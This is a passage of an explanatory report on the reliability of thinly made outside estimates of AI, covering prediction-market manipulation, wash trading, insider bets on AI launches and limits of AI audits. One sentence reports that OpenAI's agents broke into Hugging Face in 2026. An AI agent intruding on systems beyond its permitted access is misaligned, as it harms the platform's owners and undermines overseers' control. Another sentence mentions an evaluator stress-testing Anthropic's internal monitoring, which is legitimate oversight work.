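# How far outside estimates of AI capability and risk can be trusted when few people make them

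## What outside estimates of AI are and what makes a market thin

A third-party estimate of an AI system is a judgement, made by someone other than its developer, of what the system can do or what harm it could cause. It can take the form of a market price, a percentage from a panel of forecasters, a place on a leaderboard or an auditor's report. Developers publish their own test results, often in great detail, but they also sell the systems they are describing, so outsiders have reason to want a second opinion. More openness would not remove that need. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies have legitimate reasons to keep many safety details confidential, and that interpreting those details takes an expert.

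Such estimates often come from very few people. Some contracts on the future ranking of AI models have had a few dozen traders, and some outside tests of a company's safeguards are the work of one person.

### Four kinds of estimate

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Traders on exchanges such as Polymarket and Kalshi set the price by buying and selling, and one trader's losses fund another's winnings. People who do not bet mostly see these prices in the news, according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026).

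Panel forecasts involve no bets. An organiser asks experts or practised forecasters a question, such as the year in which AI will reach some milestone, and combines their answers, often by taking the median. Foundations and research budgets usually pay for the forecasts, which are meant for policymakers and researchers, though they may not read them. Metaculus, a website that collects probabilities from the public, has produced thousands of reliable forecasts over ten years with "minimal institutional impact", in the words of its former technology chief, who wrote the Asterisk article.

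Ratings come from votes or from benchmarks. On LMArena, a public website, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operator pays the costs and turns the votes into a rating for each model, called the Arena score. A benchmark is a set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Academics, nonprofits and companies write benchmarks, funded by grants or investors. Vals AI, a startup that tests models on tasks from particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Developers quote ratings when they launch a model, and customers use them to choose between models.

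Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a qualified outsider's systematic examination of a company's activities, records, technologies and claims, done to give assurance that the company's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. They add that audits as deep as they want did not yet exist at the end of 2025. Most assessors had the same access as an ordinary user. Lawmakers and journalists now also use the word for smaller pieces of work. Many of these come from METR, a nonprofit that studies AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision). In May and June 2026, it published a review of one section of an Anthropic risk report and a pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Assessors are funded in different ways. METR is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. CNBC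 reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for evaluators who will work inside the company. The people who rely on audits include regulators, insurers, investors and business customers.

### Reading a price as a probability

A contract that pays 1 dollar if an event happens and nothing otherwise might trade at 30 cents. Someone who gives the event a 40% chance expects the contract to pay 40 cents on average, for a gain of 10 cents. Someone who gives it a 20% chance would do better to buy the opposite contract, which costs 70 cents and pays 1 dollar if the event does not happen, because they expect it to pay 80 cents on average. Buying the first contract pushes its price up and buying the opposite one pushes it down, until the price settles where the two balance. This is why people usually read a price of 30 cents as a probability of 30%.

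It is less obvious whose probability this is. The economist Charles Manski argued in 2004 that little theory supported the usual reading, and a simple case shows the difficulty. Suppose every trader has the same budget and stakes all of it. The price settles at 30 cents when 30% of the traders think the event has a more than 30% chance of happening and the other 70% think it has a lower chance. (Of every $100 staked, $30 buys 100 contracts at 30 cents, and $70 buys the 100 opposite contracts at 70 cents.) The price depends on how many traders are on each side, not on how strongly they hold their beliefs. If the buyers put the chance barely above 30% and everyone else is sure the event will not happen, the average belief is about 9%. If the buyers are certain it will happen and everyone else puts the chance just under 30%, the average is about 51%.

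Real traders are usually more cautious than that. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) set out conditions under which the price equals the traders' mean belief, and showed that the two are usually close for a broad class of models. How close depends on how much the traders dislike risk and how widely their beliefs vary. So the usual reading is a fair approximation, but the average covers only the people who traded, and those who put in more money generally count for more.

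The probability also applies only to the outcome as the contract words it. One Polymarket contract asked whether Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also builds AI models, would have the third-best model at the end of 2025. Struct's *Will Meituan have the #3 AI model at the end of December*, a page from a data tracker, lists the contract's resolution source, meaning the published figure that decides who wins. It was the Arena score at noon on 31 December, adjusted for the style of answers, with ties broken alphabetically. A contract on OpenAI for the following month used the ranking without that adjustment, according to Struct's *Will OpenAI have the third best AI model*. The two prices look comparable but were forecasts of different numbers. Both were also estimates of another third-party estimate, so any fault in the votes on LMArena also affects the people holding the contracts.

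### Thin markets

The Meituan contract drew 56 traders and about $10,000 in trades, and the OpenAI contract drew 221 traders and $129,000. Both markets are thin in the ordinary sense that so few people trade that one trader can change the result. One person can also change a rating based on a few hundred votes or a median of a dozen forecasts.

Headline trading totals hide how common thin markets are. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) covers $61 billion of nominal trading across 1.3 million markets, an average of under $50,000 per market. The typical market has less than that because a few famous ones account for so much of the trading. Risk.net's analysis in *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket ‘too thin’ for institutional use* found that even contracts on financial and economic events traded patchily, and that orders moved their prices a long way. AI accounts for a small part of prediction market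 trading. Asterisk counted dozens of markets on AI, with $25 million in volume on which laboratory would have the top model by a given date.

The evidence conflicts on whether thin markets forecast badly. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites a study by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets from the 2024 US election cycle. PredictIt, the exchange with the lowest volume and a limit of $850 per trader, was the most accurate at 93%, and Polymarket, the largest, was the least accurate. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) ranks PredictIt below the exchanges without such a limit, which gave Donald Trump a 57 to 60% chance on average over the final month, compared with PredictIt's 53%. The two comparisons measure different things. The 93% is the share of markets that pointed in the right direction, whatever the margin, and the exchanges did not all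 list the same questions. The Trump figures concern one event, and because he won, the exchange with the highest figure was bound to look the most accurate.

Two larger samples do not settle it either. Among nearly 6,800 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts on potentially useful questions, Asterisk found that higher volume went with higher accuracy only for contracts that ran for 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample. It suggests one possible reason is that a few people betting thousands of dollars each can produce a large volume, which makes volume a poor guide to the number of traders. *Polymarket-v1 Database* reports smaller forecast errors in markets with a wide gap between buying and selling prices, a common sign of thinness, and attributes this to informed specialists who trade in niches that casual bettors ignore. That seems plausible. A price set by five well-informed people may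 be excellent, but it depends entirely on those five, and a reader usually can't find out who they are.

Auditing is thin in a different way, because a few qualified evaluators serve a few very large companies. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, CNBC reports, and Vals AI about 30, while the leading laboratories employ thousands and have raised tens of billions of dollars. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, METR investigated with a team of two employees and a contractor. Earlier that year, a single METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring system to find its weaknesses. Hiring more people is hard because few have the skills. "The AI universe is a very small one," the law professor Kevin Frazier told Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*.

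There are also few companies to evaluate. METR lists five with which it has piloted risk assessments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. An evaluator who falls out with one of them loses access to a large part of the field, and since the companies choose whether to grant access, "you have to stay on their good side", as the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan put it in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what happens when financial auditors earn most of their revenue from a small number of large clients.

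### Error, bias and manipulation

Some estimates are wrong because of bad luck. If two models are equally good and 100 people vote between them, chance alone can put one model's share anywhere from about 40% to 60%. With 10,000 votes the range narrows to between 49% and 51%, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes. Thin markets are prone to this error, and they also make it hard to tell bad luck from a bad method. During the pandemic, Kalshi ran weekly contracts on Covid cases that averaged $8,000 in volume. Asterisk recounts that one of them, on German cases, was priced at 3% a week before the Omicron wave and then paid out. Events with a true probability of 3% sometimes happen, so one miss proves little, and a market with little trading has few firm prices by which to judge its other estimates.

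Bias is unintended error that leans in the same direction each time. More data does not remove it, but well-funded traders who bet against it sometimes do. On Kalshi, casual traders tend to bet in line with their politics, but *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* finds that most of the money traded comes from large traders who bet without regard to party, and they keep the bias out of the price. PredictIt's betting limit prevented any one trader from doing this. A $10,000 market may have no such limit, but hardly anyone will do a week's research for a share of so little money.

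Auditors can be honest and still be biased in this sense. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before release, and anything they miss in that time makes the model look safer than it is. Evaluators who work inside a company can also be biased by social ties. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026), the mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who has audited around 30 AI companies, says that these evaluators go to the Friday drinks and the people they ought to criticise become almost their friends. With only a few evaluators, there may be no second team to catch what the first one missed.

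Manipulation means deliberately changing an estimate, or the thing it measures, for gain. This is easier in a thin market, where a trader who wants to move the market has fewer people to outbid and a company that wants a mild report has fewer evaluators to influence. Ordinary checking catches mistakes more easily than deceit, which is why financial auditors distinguish sharply between error and fraud. Brundage and colleagues make the same distinction for AI. Only the highest of their four proposed assurance levels would rule out serious deception by the company, and they do not think that level is feasible yet.

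When few people are trading, it is hard for an outsider to tell why a price moved. A jump from 30 to 45 cents may come from one person's whim, a mistake that several traders share, real news that only an insider has, or a trader trying to attract press coverage.

### Decisions that rest on these numbers

Lawmakers are relying on audits in particular. In September 2026 California's governor signed one law that sets standards for independent verification organisations, the bodies that would employ AI auditors, and another that creates a register of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Illinois had passed a law in July under which auditors check whether companies keep their own promises. A Massachusetts bill would add an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months, Irwin writes,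 and a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, which she thinks is unlikely to pass in the current Congress, would have auditors judge whether the largest developers' safety practices are good enough. Who would license and pay the auditors was still undecided in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) appeared.

Test results also help companies decide whether to release a model, postpone it or restrict what the public can do with it, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes. Much of their use in purchasing and insurance is still to come. Brundage and colleagues expect firms and government agencies without their own experts to rely on a shared audit when they buy. Some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether, and an audit could give them the data to price a policy. Investors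 want similar evidence before they commit money.

Market prices on AI are much weaker evidence so far. An article in Asterisk judges the AI contracts too poor to help anyone choose a model, a supplier or a regulation. Its author has some interest in that verdict, because he runs a company that provides AI forecasts, a rival product. Still, one contract he describes is on which AI will be best this week, and it is hard to see how someone buying AI would use the answer.

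### Four questions to put to an estimate

Because the kinds of estimate differ so much, it helps to ask the same things of each:

1. Who gains if it is wrong?
2. What does it cost to change it?
3. Who would notice?
4. What evidence can an outsider check?

The people who would most obviously gain from distorting the Meituan contract are traders who bet on the wrong outcome, but they could not gain much because only about $10,000 changed hands. A trader could move the price by outbidding a few dozen people. Changing the outcome would be harder because it required shifting a public ranking, though a company might want a better rank for unrelated reasons. All 56 traders had money at stake, which gave them a reason to watch. An outsider could read the settlement rule and look up the ranking on the day.

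The answers are quite different for an audit of a large developer. The company gains from a mild report, and the sums involved are enormous. It may not need to spend anything to change the result, since a shorter visit or narrower access may be enough. The evaluators and the company's staff are best placed to notice, but staff may hesitate to speak. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026 and that two of them believe the reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which the company disputes. Outsiders can read any published report, but rarely the contract behind it, which Brundage and colleagues describe as typically bespoke and confidential.

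## What it costs to move a prediction market price

Some prediction markets set prices with a published formula, so anyone can calculate in advance what it costs to move a price. On others, the cost depends on the offers traders have open at the time. In both cases, someone who pushes a price gets shares for their money, so they usually spend far more than they should expect to lose.

### Prices set by a formula

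On Manifold, a website where users bet mostly with play money, every trade is with an automated market maker, so a buyer does not have to wait for a seller. The market maker is a program that holds a pool of shares and quotes a price for any quantity. The shares come in opposite pairs, yes and no, and the winning one pays 1 unit of currency. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes the simplest pricing formula of this kind, the constant product rule. If the pool holds y yes shares and n no shares, a yes share costs n/(n + y), so yes shares become more expensive as the pool's supply of them shrinks. Each trade must leave the product of y and n unchanged.

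Suppose the pool holds 1,000 yes shares and 1,000 no shares, which makes the price 1,000/2,000, or 50%. A trader spends 105.5 units on yes shares. The program turns this money into 105.5 yes shares and 105.5 no shares, which is safe because exactly one share of each pair will pay out, and adds them to the pool, which now holds 1,105.5 of each. It then gives the trader yes shares until the product of the two share counts is back at 1,000,000. The trader receives about 201 yes shares, leaving 904.5 yes shares and 1,105.5 no shares in the pool, so the new price is 1,105.5/2,010, or 55%.

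If the true chance is still 50%, the trader's 201 shares are worth 100.5 units on average, for an expected loss of about 5 units. The trader risks losing 105.5 units for a chance to gain 95.5. But someone with a reason to want a higher price might think an expected loss of 5 units is well worth it.

| Shares of each kind in the pool | Price move | Units spent | Yes shares bought | Expected loss if the true chance is 50% |
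|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% to 55% | 105.5 | 201 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50% to 60% | 225 | 408 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 50% to 90% | 2,000 | 2,667 | 667 |
| 100,000 | 50% to 55% | 10,554 | 20,101 | 504 |

A pool 100 times larger multiplies both the spending needed to move the price and the expected loss by 100. Doubling the push from 5 points to 10 roughly doubles the spending but quadruples the expected loss, so small distortions are disproportionately cheap.

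The manipulator's expected loss is also the expected gain for whoever corrects the price. A trader who knows that the true chance is 50% and pushes the price back down can expect to win those 5 units. When Rasooly and Rozzi ran their main experiment, 100 units on Manifold cost $1, so the reward in the smaller pool would have been 5 cents.

### Prices set by an order book

Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi trade with each other by posting offers to buy or sell a number of shares at a stated price. The list of standing offers is called the order book. To push a price from 50 to 55 cents, a trader has to buy every share on sale at up to 55 cents. If 200 shares are on sale at each price from 51 to 55 cents, this costs $530, with an expected loss of $30 if the true chance is 50%. The amount of money needed to move the price by a given amount, here $530, is a measure of the market's depth.

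No formula guarantees that depth, because the people who posted the offers can withdraw them at any moment, and others may post new ones as soon as the price moves. In *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, Dubach (2026) studied 600 Polymarket markets in early 2026 and found that offers were spread fairly evenly across the ten best prices. In the typical market, the best price had only about 14% of them, so a trader who buys all the offers at that price can expect to find nearly as many at each of the next few prices.

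The typical market had the equivalent of 32 equally active traders supplying offers. A tenth of the markets had eight or fewer, and the most concentrated had about three. Contracts on unlikely outcomes were much more expensive to trade relative to their price. The gap between the best buying and selling prices was about 2 cents for contracts near 50 cents, or 4% of the price, but about 18% of the price for contracts under 10 cents. The average AI contract probably has fewer traders supplying offers and a wider gap, since more than four-fifths of the markets studied were about cryptocurrency or sport.

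### An experiment on 817 markets

A market's depth determines how much it costs to move the price briefly. How long the price stays there depends on how other traders respond, and until recently there was little large-scale evidence on that.

Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets to three groups. They bought YES shares in one group until each price rose by 5 percentage points, bought NO shares in another until each price fell by 5 points, and left the third alone. They recorded prices hourly for 30 days and once more after 60 days. AI was the largest topic, with 103 markets. The markets had 27 traders on average. The researchers skipped any market that would have cost more than 200 units, or $2, to move.

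Their bets created a gap of 10 points between the average prices in the yes group and the no group. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 points after 30 days and 5.6 points after 60 days. Other traders had reversed a quarter of the change in the first week, and less than half of it in two months. The researchers had assigned the markets to the two groups at random, so news about the events should not have favoured either group.

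Prices recovered faster in busier markets. Traders undid 33% of the push within a week in markets with more traders than the median, and 17% in the rest. The difference was larger for recent activity, with 51% undone in markets that had more trading in the previous 24 hours and 19% in those that had less. Traders undid 47% where Metaculus had the same question, which gave them an outside estimate to compare with the price, and 23% elsewhere. Only the difference for recent activity is statistically significant at the 5% level, although the others are in the direction the researchers predicted. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, nearly two-thirds of the push remained after a week.

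One reason the other traders didn't undo the whole push is that they dislike risk and have limited money, so they stop betting before the price is all the way back. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market of eleven traders with 100 units each, whose beliefs ranged evenly from 0 to 100%. With 1,000 shares of each kind in the pool, the traders reversed about 40% of a 5-point push. With 61 traders, they reversed 82%. The other reason is that people learn from prices. A trader who sees a price of 55% may conclude that other traders know something they don't, and raise their own estimate. In the extreme case where every simulated trader adopted the market price as their own belief, the price did not recover at all.

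Play money might make people careless about correcting prices, although Manifold users could donate their winnings to charity, and many did. The researchers tested this when Manifold introduced markets in a currency that users could redeem for dollars. From December 2024 to February 2025, they moved 110 of these markets up or down by 4 points, spending an average of $15.72 per market. The 8-point gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down fell to 5.9 points after a day and 4.6 points by the sixth day. Prices recovered faster than in the main experiment, but these markets were also busier. Among markets with some trading in the previous 24 hours, traders undid 43% of the push with redeemable currency and 51% with play money.

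### The argument that manipulators improve accuracy

Many economists expected manipulation to fail, and some thought it could even help. In *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (2009), Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea modelled a market in which one trader wants the price at a level the others are unsure of. The others can correct for the manipulator's average bias, so only the unpredictable part affects the price, leaving it sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Those errors make it more profitable to find out the truth, so more traders become informed, and the price can end up more accurate than it would have been without the manipulator.

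Earlier experiments seemed to support this optimism. In 2006, Hanson, Oprea and David Porter reported on a laboratory market in which some traders earned more if the price was high. The other traders adjusted the prices at which they would trade, and accuracy did not suffer. In a study published in 1998, Colin Camerer placed bets on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. Rasooly and Rozzi report that the effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf made 15 bets on two linked markets about the 2000 US presidential election and found that prices soon recovered. Those markets were on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) summarizes the literature as largely concluding that manipulation need not make prices less accurate.

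The Manifold results are hard to reconcile with that conclusion as a general rule, but differences between the studies explain much of the disagreement. Hanson and Oprea's argument requires a reward large enough to justify the effort of becoming informed. Correcting a 5-point error in a small Manifold pool would have earned a trader a few cents, which is too little to motivate research on the future of AI. Their argument also assumes traders know that a manipulator may be present, but Manifold's users had no particular reason to suspect one and could reasonably treat a price change as a sign of new information.

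Racetrack bettors have seen thousands of similar races and probably agree fairly closely on what the odds should be, so an unusual price is easy to spot. People have no such agreement about which company will have the best model next spring. Camerer also canceled his bets, and the races were over within minutes, while the bets on Manifold stayed in place for weeks.

A study of fifteen bets on two linked markets could easily miss a few points of lasting distortion, because ordinary price movements would hide it. The size of each bet's effect also matters, since traders are more likely to question a jump from 5% to 90% than a plausible 5-point change. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that very large pushes would persuade fewer people and so fade more. They also think their experiment understates the danger, because a real manipulator could bet again.

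Manifold seems the closest of these comparisons to a thinly traded contract on AI, since it had few traders, small sums and questions on which people disagreed. Nobody has run a similar experiment on the deepest election markets, and it would be expensive to try.

Manipulation can also do harm without changing any price. In a laboratory experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), managers made decisions with the help of a market that someone might be manipulating. They relied too little on the information in the prices, and suspicion led them to worse decisions even when there was no manipulator.

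### How thin the AI contracts are

In mid-June 2026, a Polymarket contract on which AI model would rank first on 20 June had attracted 105 traders and about $8,000 in trades across all the models on offer, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20?*. The favourite stood at 83% with about $4,000 in trades, and the runner-up at 12% with $2,400.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, analysed 173.7 million trades from 2024 and 2025. For each market, they measured how far the price usually moved per dollar of net buying and used this to calculate how much money typically accompanied a 5-point move. The median was $21,773 overall, $110,183 for sport and $8,144 for technology. The technology figure is about as much as the June contract had attracted in total.

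This estimate is based on past trades and does not count the offers standing at the time. Only 43% of the markets examined showed a clear enough relationship to produce a figure. The method also needed at least 1,000 trades per market, and the June contract had only 493, so the smallest AI contracts may be cheaper to move than the technology figure suggests. In March 2026, for example, the standing orders between prices of 90% and 75% totaled only about $370 on a Polymarket contract about whether Anthropic would reach a valuation of $500 billion.

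A manipulator can sell the shares later, so the true cost is, as Ibrahim and Zaki point out, only a fraction of the sums they measured. But keeping a price at a false level can cost far more than getting it there, because each trader who bets against it forces the manipulator to buy more. Someone who wants to profit would do better to know the result in advance or to influence the ranking that settles the contract.

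A false price is only useful to a manipulator if the right people see it, so Ibrahim and Zaki also counted how often news articles quoted a market's odds in the week after a sharp move. Articles quoted the odds after 0.55% of moves in the least prominent fifth of markets and 6.93% in the most prominent fifth. The most prominent markets were also about 11 times as expensive to move. The cost of moving a market divided by the chance of being quoted was between $700,000 and $1 million in every fifth, so no group was both cheap to move and widely quoted.

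That is only partly reassuring about obscure AI contracts. The study covers news articles, but people who follow AI closely also see market prices in newsletters and on forums. Someone who wants to influence a few hundred of these readers may not need newspaper coverage. Ibrahim and Zaki note that even $1 million is a small sum for a company or campaign with a large stake in the market price.

### Why trading volume can mislead

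Readers often use trading volume to judge whether to take a price seriously, because platforms display it prominently. Traders can inflate volume by wash trading, which means buying and selling with themselves or with partners so that nobody's position really changes. One motive is the hope of free tokens, which some cryptocurrency platforms give to their most active users.

Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, looked for groups of Polymarket accounts that traded almost entirely with one another. They estimated that trades with suspicious patterns made up nearly 60% of volume at the peak in December 2024. "Wash trading doesn't add liquidity or information to the market," Yash Kanoria, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025). The researchers stress that their figures are estimates, partly because honest automated trading can look much the same.

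Other methods give very different estimates of wash trading. Schwartz (2024), in *Election betting site Polymarket gives Trump a 67% chance of winning*, reported that the research firm Chaos Labs estimated that wash trading made up about a third of the volume in the presidential election market. Dubach found a median of 1% across his 600 markets in early 2026, with a maximum of 22%. He counted only trades in which one account was on both sides, or in which two accounts swapped roles within about four minutes. Larger rings of accounts would escape this test, so his figure is a minimum. It also covers a later period, and wash trading may have declined by then.

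Even honest trades can produce a misleading total, depending on how a platform counts them. Polymarket reported $2.7 billion in bets on the 2024 presidential election, but Schwartz writes that another research firm, Inca Digital, found only about $1.75 billion in actual transactions. According to Chaos Labs, the platform had counted each share as a dollar, whatever the buyer paid, so a 1-cent share in a hopeless candidate added $1 to the total. This method exaggerates most for long shots, which are common in contracts that list many AI models.

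Volume would still be a poor measure of depth even if every trade were genuine and every dollar correctly counted, because the cost of moving a price depends on the offers open now, not on past trades. A contract can trade heavily on the day of a model launch and have almost no offers a week later. The order book is a better guide, and the number of separate traders also helps, although one person can open several accounts. Outsiders can check some of this on Polymarket because it records its trades on a public blockchain.

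### Making a price harder to move

An exchange can limit how much one person may bet, as PredictIt and the Iowa Electronic Markets did. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a simulation in which traders with a lot of money could distort prices for a while, and concludes that regulators should consider maximum order sizes. But caps also limit the people who would correct a false price, as PredictIt's experience with partisan bias showed. Caps are also harder to enforce on a platform like Polymarket, where traders use pseudonyms.

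The alternative is to pay for more depth. Under the constant product rule, a sponsor who puts in 1,000 units gets a pool of 1,000 yes shares and 1,000 no shares. If traders then push the price from 50% to 90% and the event happens, the pool is left with 333 yes shares and the sponsor has lost 667 units, before any fees. The sponsor's loss approaches the full 1,000 units as traders push the price closer to the right answer. To make a 5-point push cost 10,554 units instead of 105.5, the sponsor has to risk 100,000 units. A contract that lists ten AI models as separate yes-or-no questions needs ten such pools.

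On an order book, a sponsor can instead pay traders to keep offers open near the current price. The sponsor must set the terms carefully, because payments based on volume would reward wash trading.

The sponsor's losses go to traders who bet correctly, so a subsidy buys information. In the larger pool, the expected reward for correcting a 5-point error is 504 units instead of 5, which makes Hanson and Oprea's argument much more plausible. But a false price is also harder to correct in a deeper pool. Rasooly and Rozzi expect a push of a given size to last longer in a market with more money in it, if the other traders are cautious or short of funds. If somebody pushed the price in the larger pool from 50% to 55%, eleven traders with 100 units each could lower it only to 54.4% by spending everything they had on "no" shares. The subsidy helps only if the larger reward attracts traders with more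 money.

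## Traders who know the outcome in advance or can change it

Traders who push a price away from the truth usually lose money. Traders can expect a profit if they already know how a contract will settle or can make it settle in their favor.

If a contract depends on whether a company will release a new AI model by Friday, an engineer at the company may know that the launch is planned for Thursday, and her manager may be able to delay it until Saturday. If the contract depends instead on the model's LMArena rank, an outsider could cast false votes to change the rank without changing the model.

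The engineer's bets move the price towards the truth. The manager's bets also make the price correct, but only because she changed the event to match her bets. The stranger's bets make the price a good forecast of a false ranking, which will mislead anyone who reads it as a judgement of the model.

### Suspicious bets on AI companies

In all the known cases involving AI companies, the traders may have known the outcome in advance. In December 2025, the holders of a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 in total, The Information reported. Nobody has shown that the account holders had inside information, and they may have guessed well.

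OpenAI went further in February 2026, when it dismissed an employee after an internal investigation. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, which relays reporting by Wired, quotes the company's conclusion that the employee had used confidential information "in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI did not name the person, and no court has tested the company's finding.

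Gizmodo also describes an analysis in which Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as likely to come from people with inside knowledge of OpenAI. These included bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. Before OpenAI launched its web browser in 2025, 13 accounts with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date. All of them had opened within 40 hours of the announcement. Some of the people flagged by such screening will be innocent, because a search of thousands of accounts for well-timed bets will find a few that were lucky. Luck is a less convincing explanation for 13 new accounts at once, though their owners could have heard a leak outside the company.

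Only one of these cases has reached a court, and it involved contracts about Google searches, not AI. Polymarket users were betting on who would appear in "Year in Search", Google's annual list of the most popular searches. On 27 May 2026, federal prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. They allege that he looked up the unpublished data, risked about $2.75 million between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, also sued him.

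The number of people who could have made the same bets is unclear. A Google spokesperson said in CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading* that the tool he used was available to all employees. But according to the criminal complaint, quoted in Mint's *The Google engineer accused of risking it all*, Google restricted the data to "only a limited number of employees".

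Spagnuolo asked the court to dismiss the charges on 2 September. His lawyers do not flatly deny that he profited from internal information, according to the Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). They argue that his bets were not "swaps", the type of financial contract the relevant law covers, and that the United States has no authority over an Italian in Zurich using a foreign platform. They also say the data had no commercial value to Google. No ruling appears to have been reported by early December.

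In another case, the same court refused on 26 October to dismiss the prosecution of Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US special forces soldier accused of using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president. He has pleaded not guilty. The judge accepted that the law covers trading on misappropriated information but left for trial whether the contracts are swaps, according to Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026). At a hearing on 1 December, the court expected to begin choosing a jury the following Monday, according to an AFP report in Știrile ProTV's *Polymarket a alertat justiţia în cazul soldatului de elită*. The ruling makes prosecuting AI company employees look more feasible, but it does not settle Spagnuolo's argument about foreign bets.

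### Whether insiders make prices more accurate

Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has defended informed traders, saying the market gives people a "financial incentive to divulge information". If an engineer who knows that a launch is coming buys shares at 40 cents and drives the price to 80, everyone else learns something the company was keeping quiet. This could matter for safety too, because an employee who knows that a model has failed its tests may be unable to publish this but could bet on a delay.

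This argument holds for the moment of the trade, but the public gains little if the trade comes late. The accounts that bet on OpenAI's browser gave at most 40 hours' notice of something OpenAI was about to announce anyway. Insiders also profit most by buying quietly before the price rises, so they have reason to disguise their trades. And the public can't tell from a falling price whether the cause is failed safety tests or a late data centre.

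The larger objection to insiders is their effect on everyone else in the market. A market maker is a trader who always offers to buy at one price and sell at a higher one, hoping to earn the difference. Insiders accept these offers only when the market maker has set the price too low or too high. Economists call this problem adverse selection, meaning that the people most eager to trade with you are the ones you would most like to avoid.

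Suppose a launch has a 50% chance of happening by Friday, and 100 people each trade one share that pays $1 if it happens. Ninety of them have no inside information, and half of these buy while the other half sell. The other ten know the outcome. If the launch is going ahead, those ten buy, so the market maker sells 55 shares and buys 45. At 50 cents a share, it loses $27.50 on the shares it sold and gains $22.50 on those it bought, for a net loss of $5. It loses the same amount if the launch is not going ahead, because the ten insiders then sell.

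To break even, the market maker has to sell at 55 cents and buy at 45. Each ordinary trader now expects to lose 5 cents per share. Together they expect to lose $4.50, which is what the ten insiders gain. Some ordinary traders will find this too expensive and leave. The insiders then make up a larger share of those who remain, so the gap between the buying and selling prices has to widen again.

| Ordinary traders | Insiders | Market maker sells at | Market maker buys at | Expected loss per share for an ordinary trader |
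|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 55 cents | 45 cents | 5 cents |
| 45 | 10 | 59 cents | 41 cents | 9 cents |
| 10 | 10 | 75 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |

With a gap of 50 cents between the buying and selling prices, there would be little trading. A careful outsider who put the chance of a launch at 65% would not trade, so the price would not reflect what that person knows. As such traders leave, there is also less money in the market, so a manipulator needs less to move the price.

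Real markets do not always break down in this way. According to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) found that gaps between buying and selling prices on Kalshi were only modestly wider where adverse selection was greater. Market makers even earned more in those markets, because other traders reliably bet too much on one side, and the profits from trading with them covered the losses to insiders. This requires enough careless bettors, and a contract on an AI launch with a few dozen traders may not have them. The people with the best information also nearly all work for one company. In such a market, what insiders contribute in the last two days seems worth less than the outside research they discourage in the preceding months.

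### Bitcoin contracts and the final ten seconds

Settlement manipulation means changing the resolution source to win a contract. The best evidence for it comes from Bitcoin. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, June 2026, revised November 2026) studies a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window is at or above its price at the start. A new contract opens every five minutes. A trader can buy the contract and then buy enough Bitcoin in the last few seconds to lift the price to at least its starting level.

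Manipulating the price may be worthwhile even though the Bitcoin market is much larger than the market for these contracts. In a typical five minutes, people traded about $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance, the largest exchange, compared with about 105,000 of the one-dollar contracts. The manipulator only has to push at the end, and only when the price is close. Bitcoin typically moved less than 0.07% in five minutes, so a very small push could decide the result.

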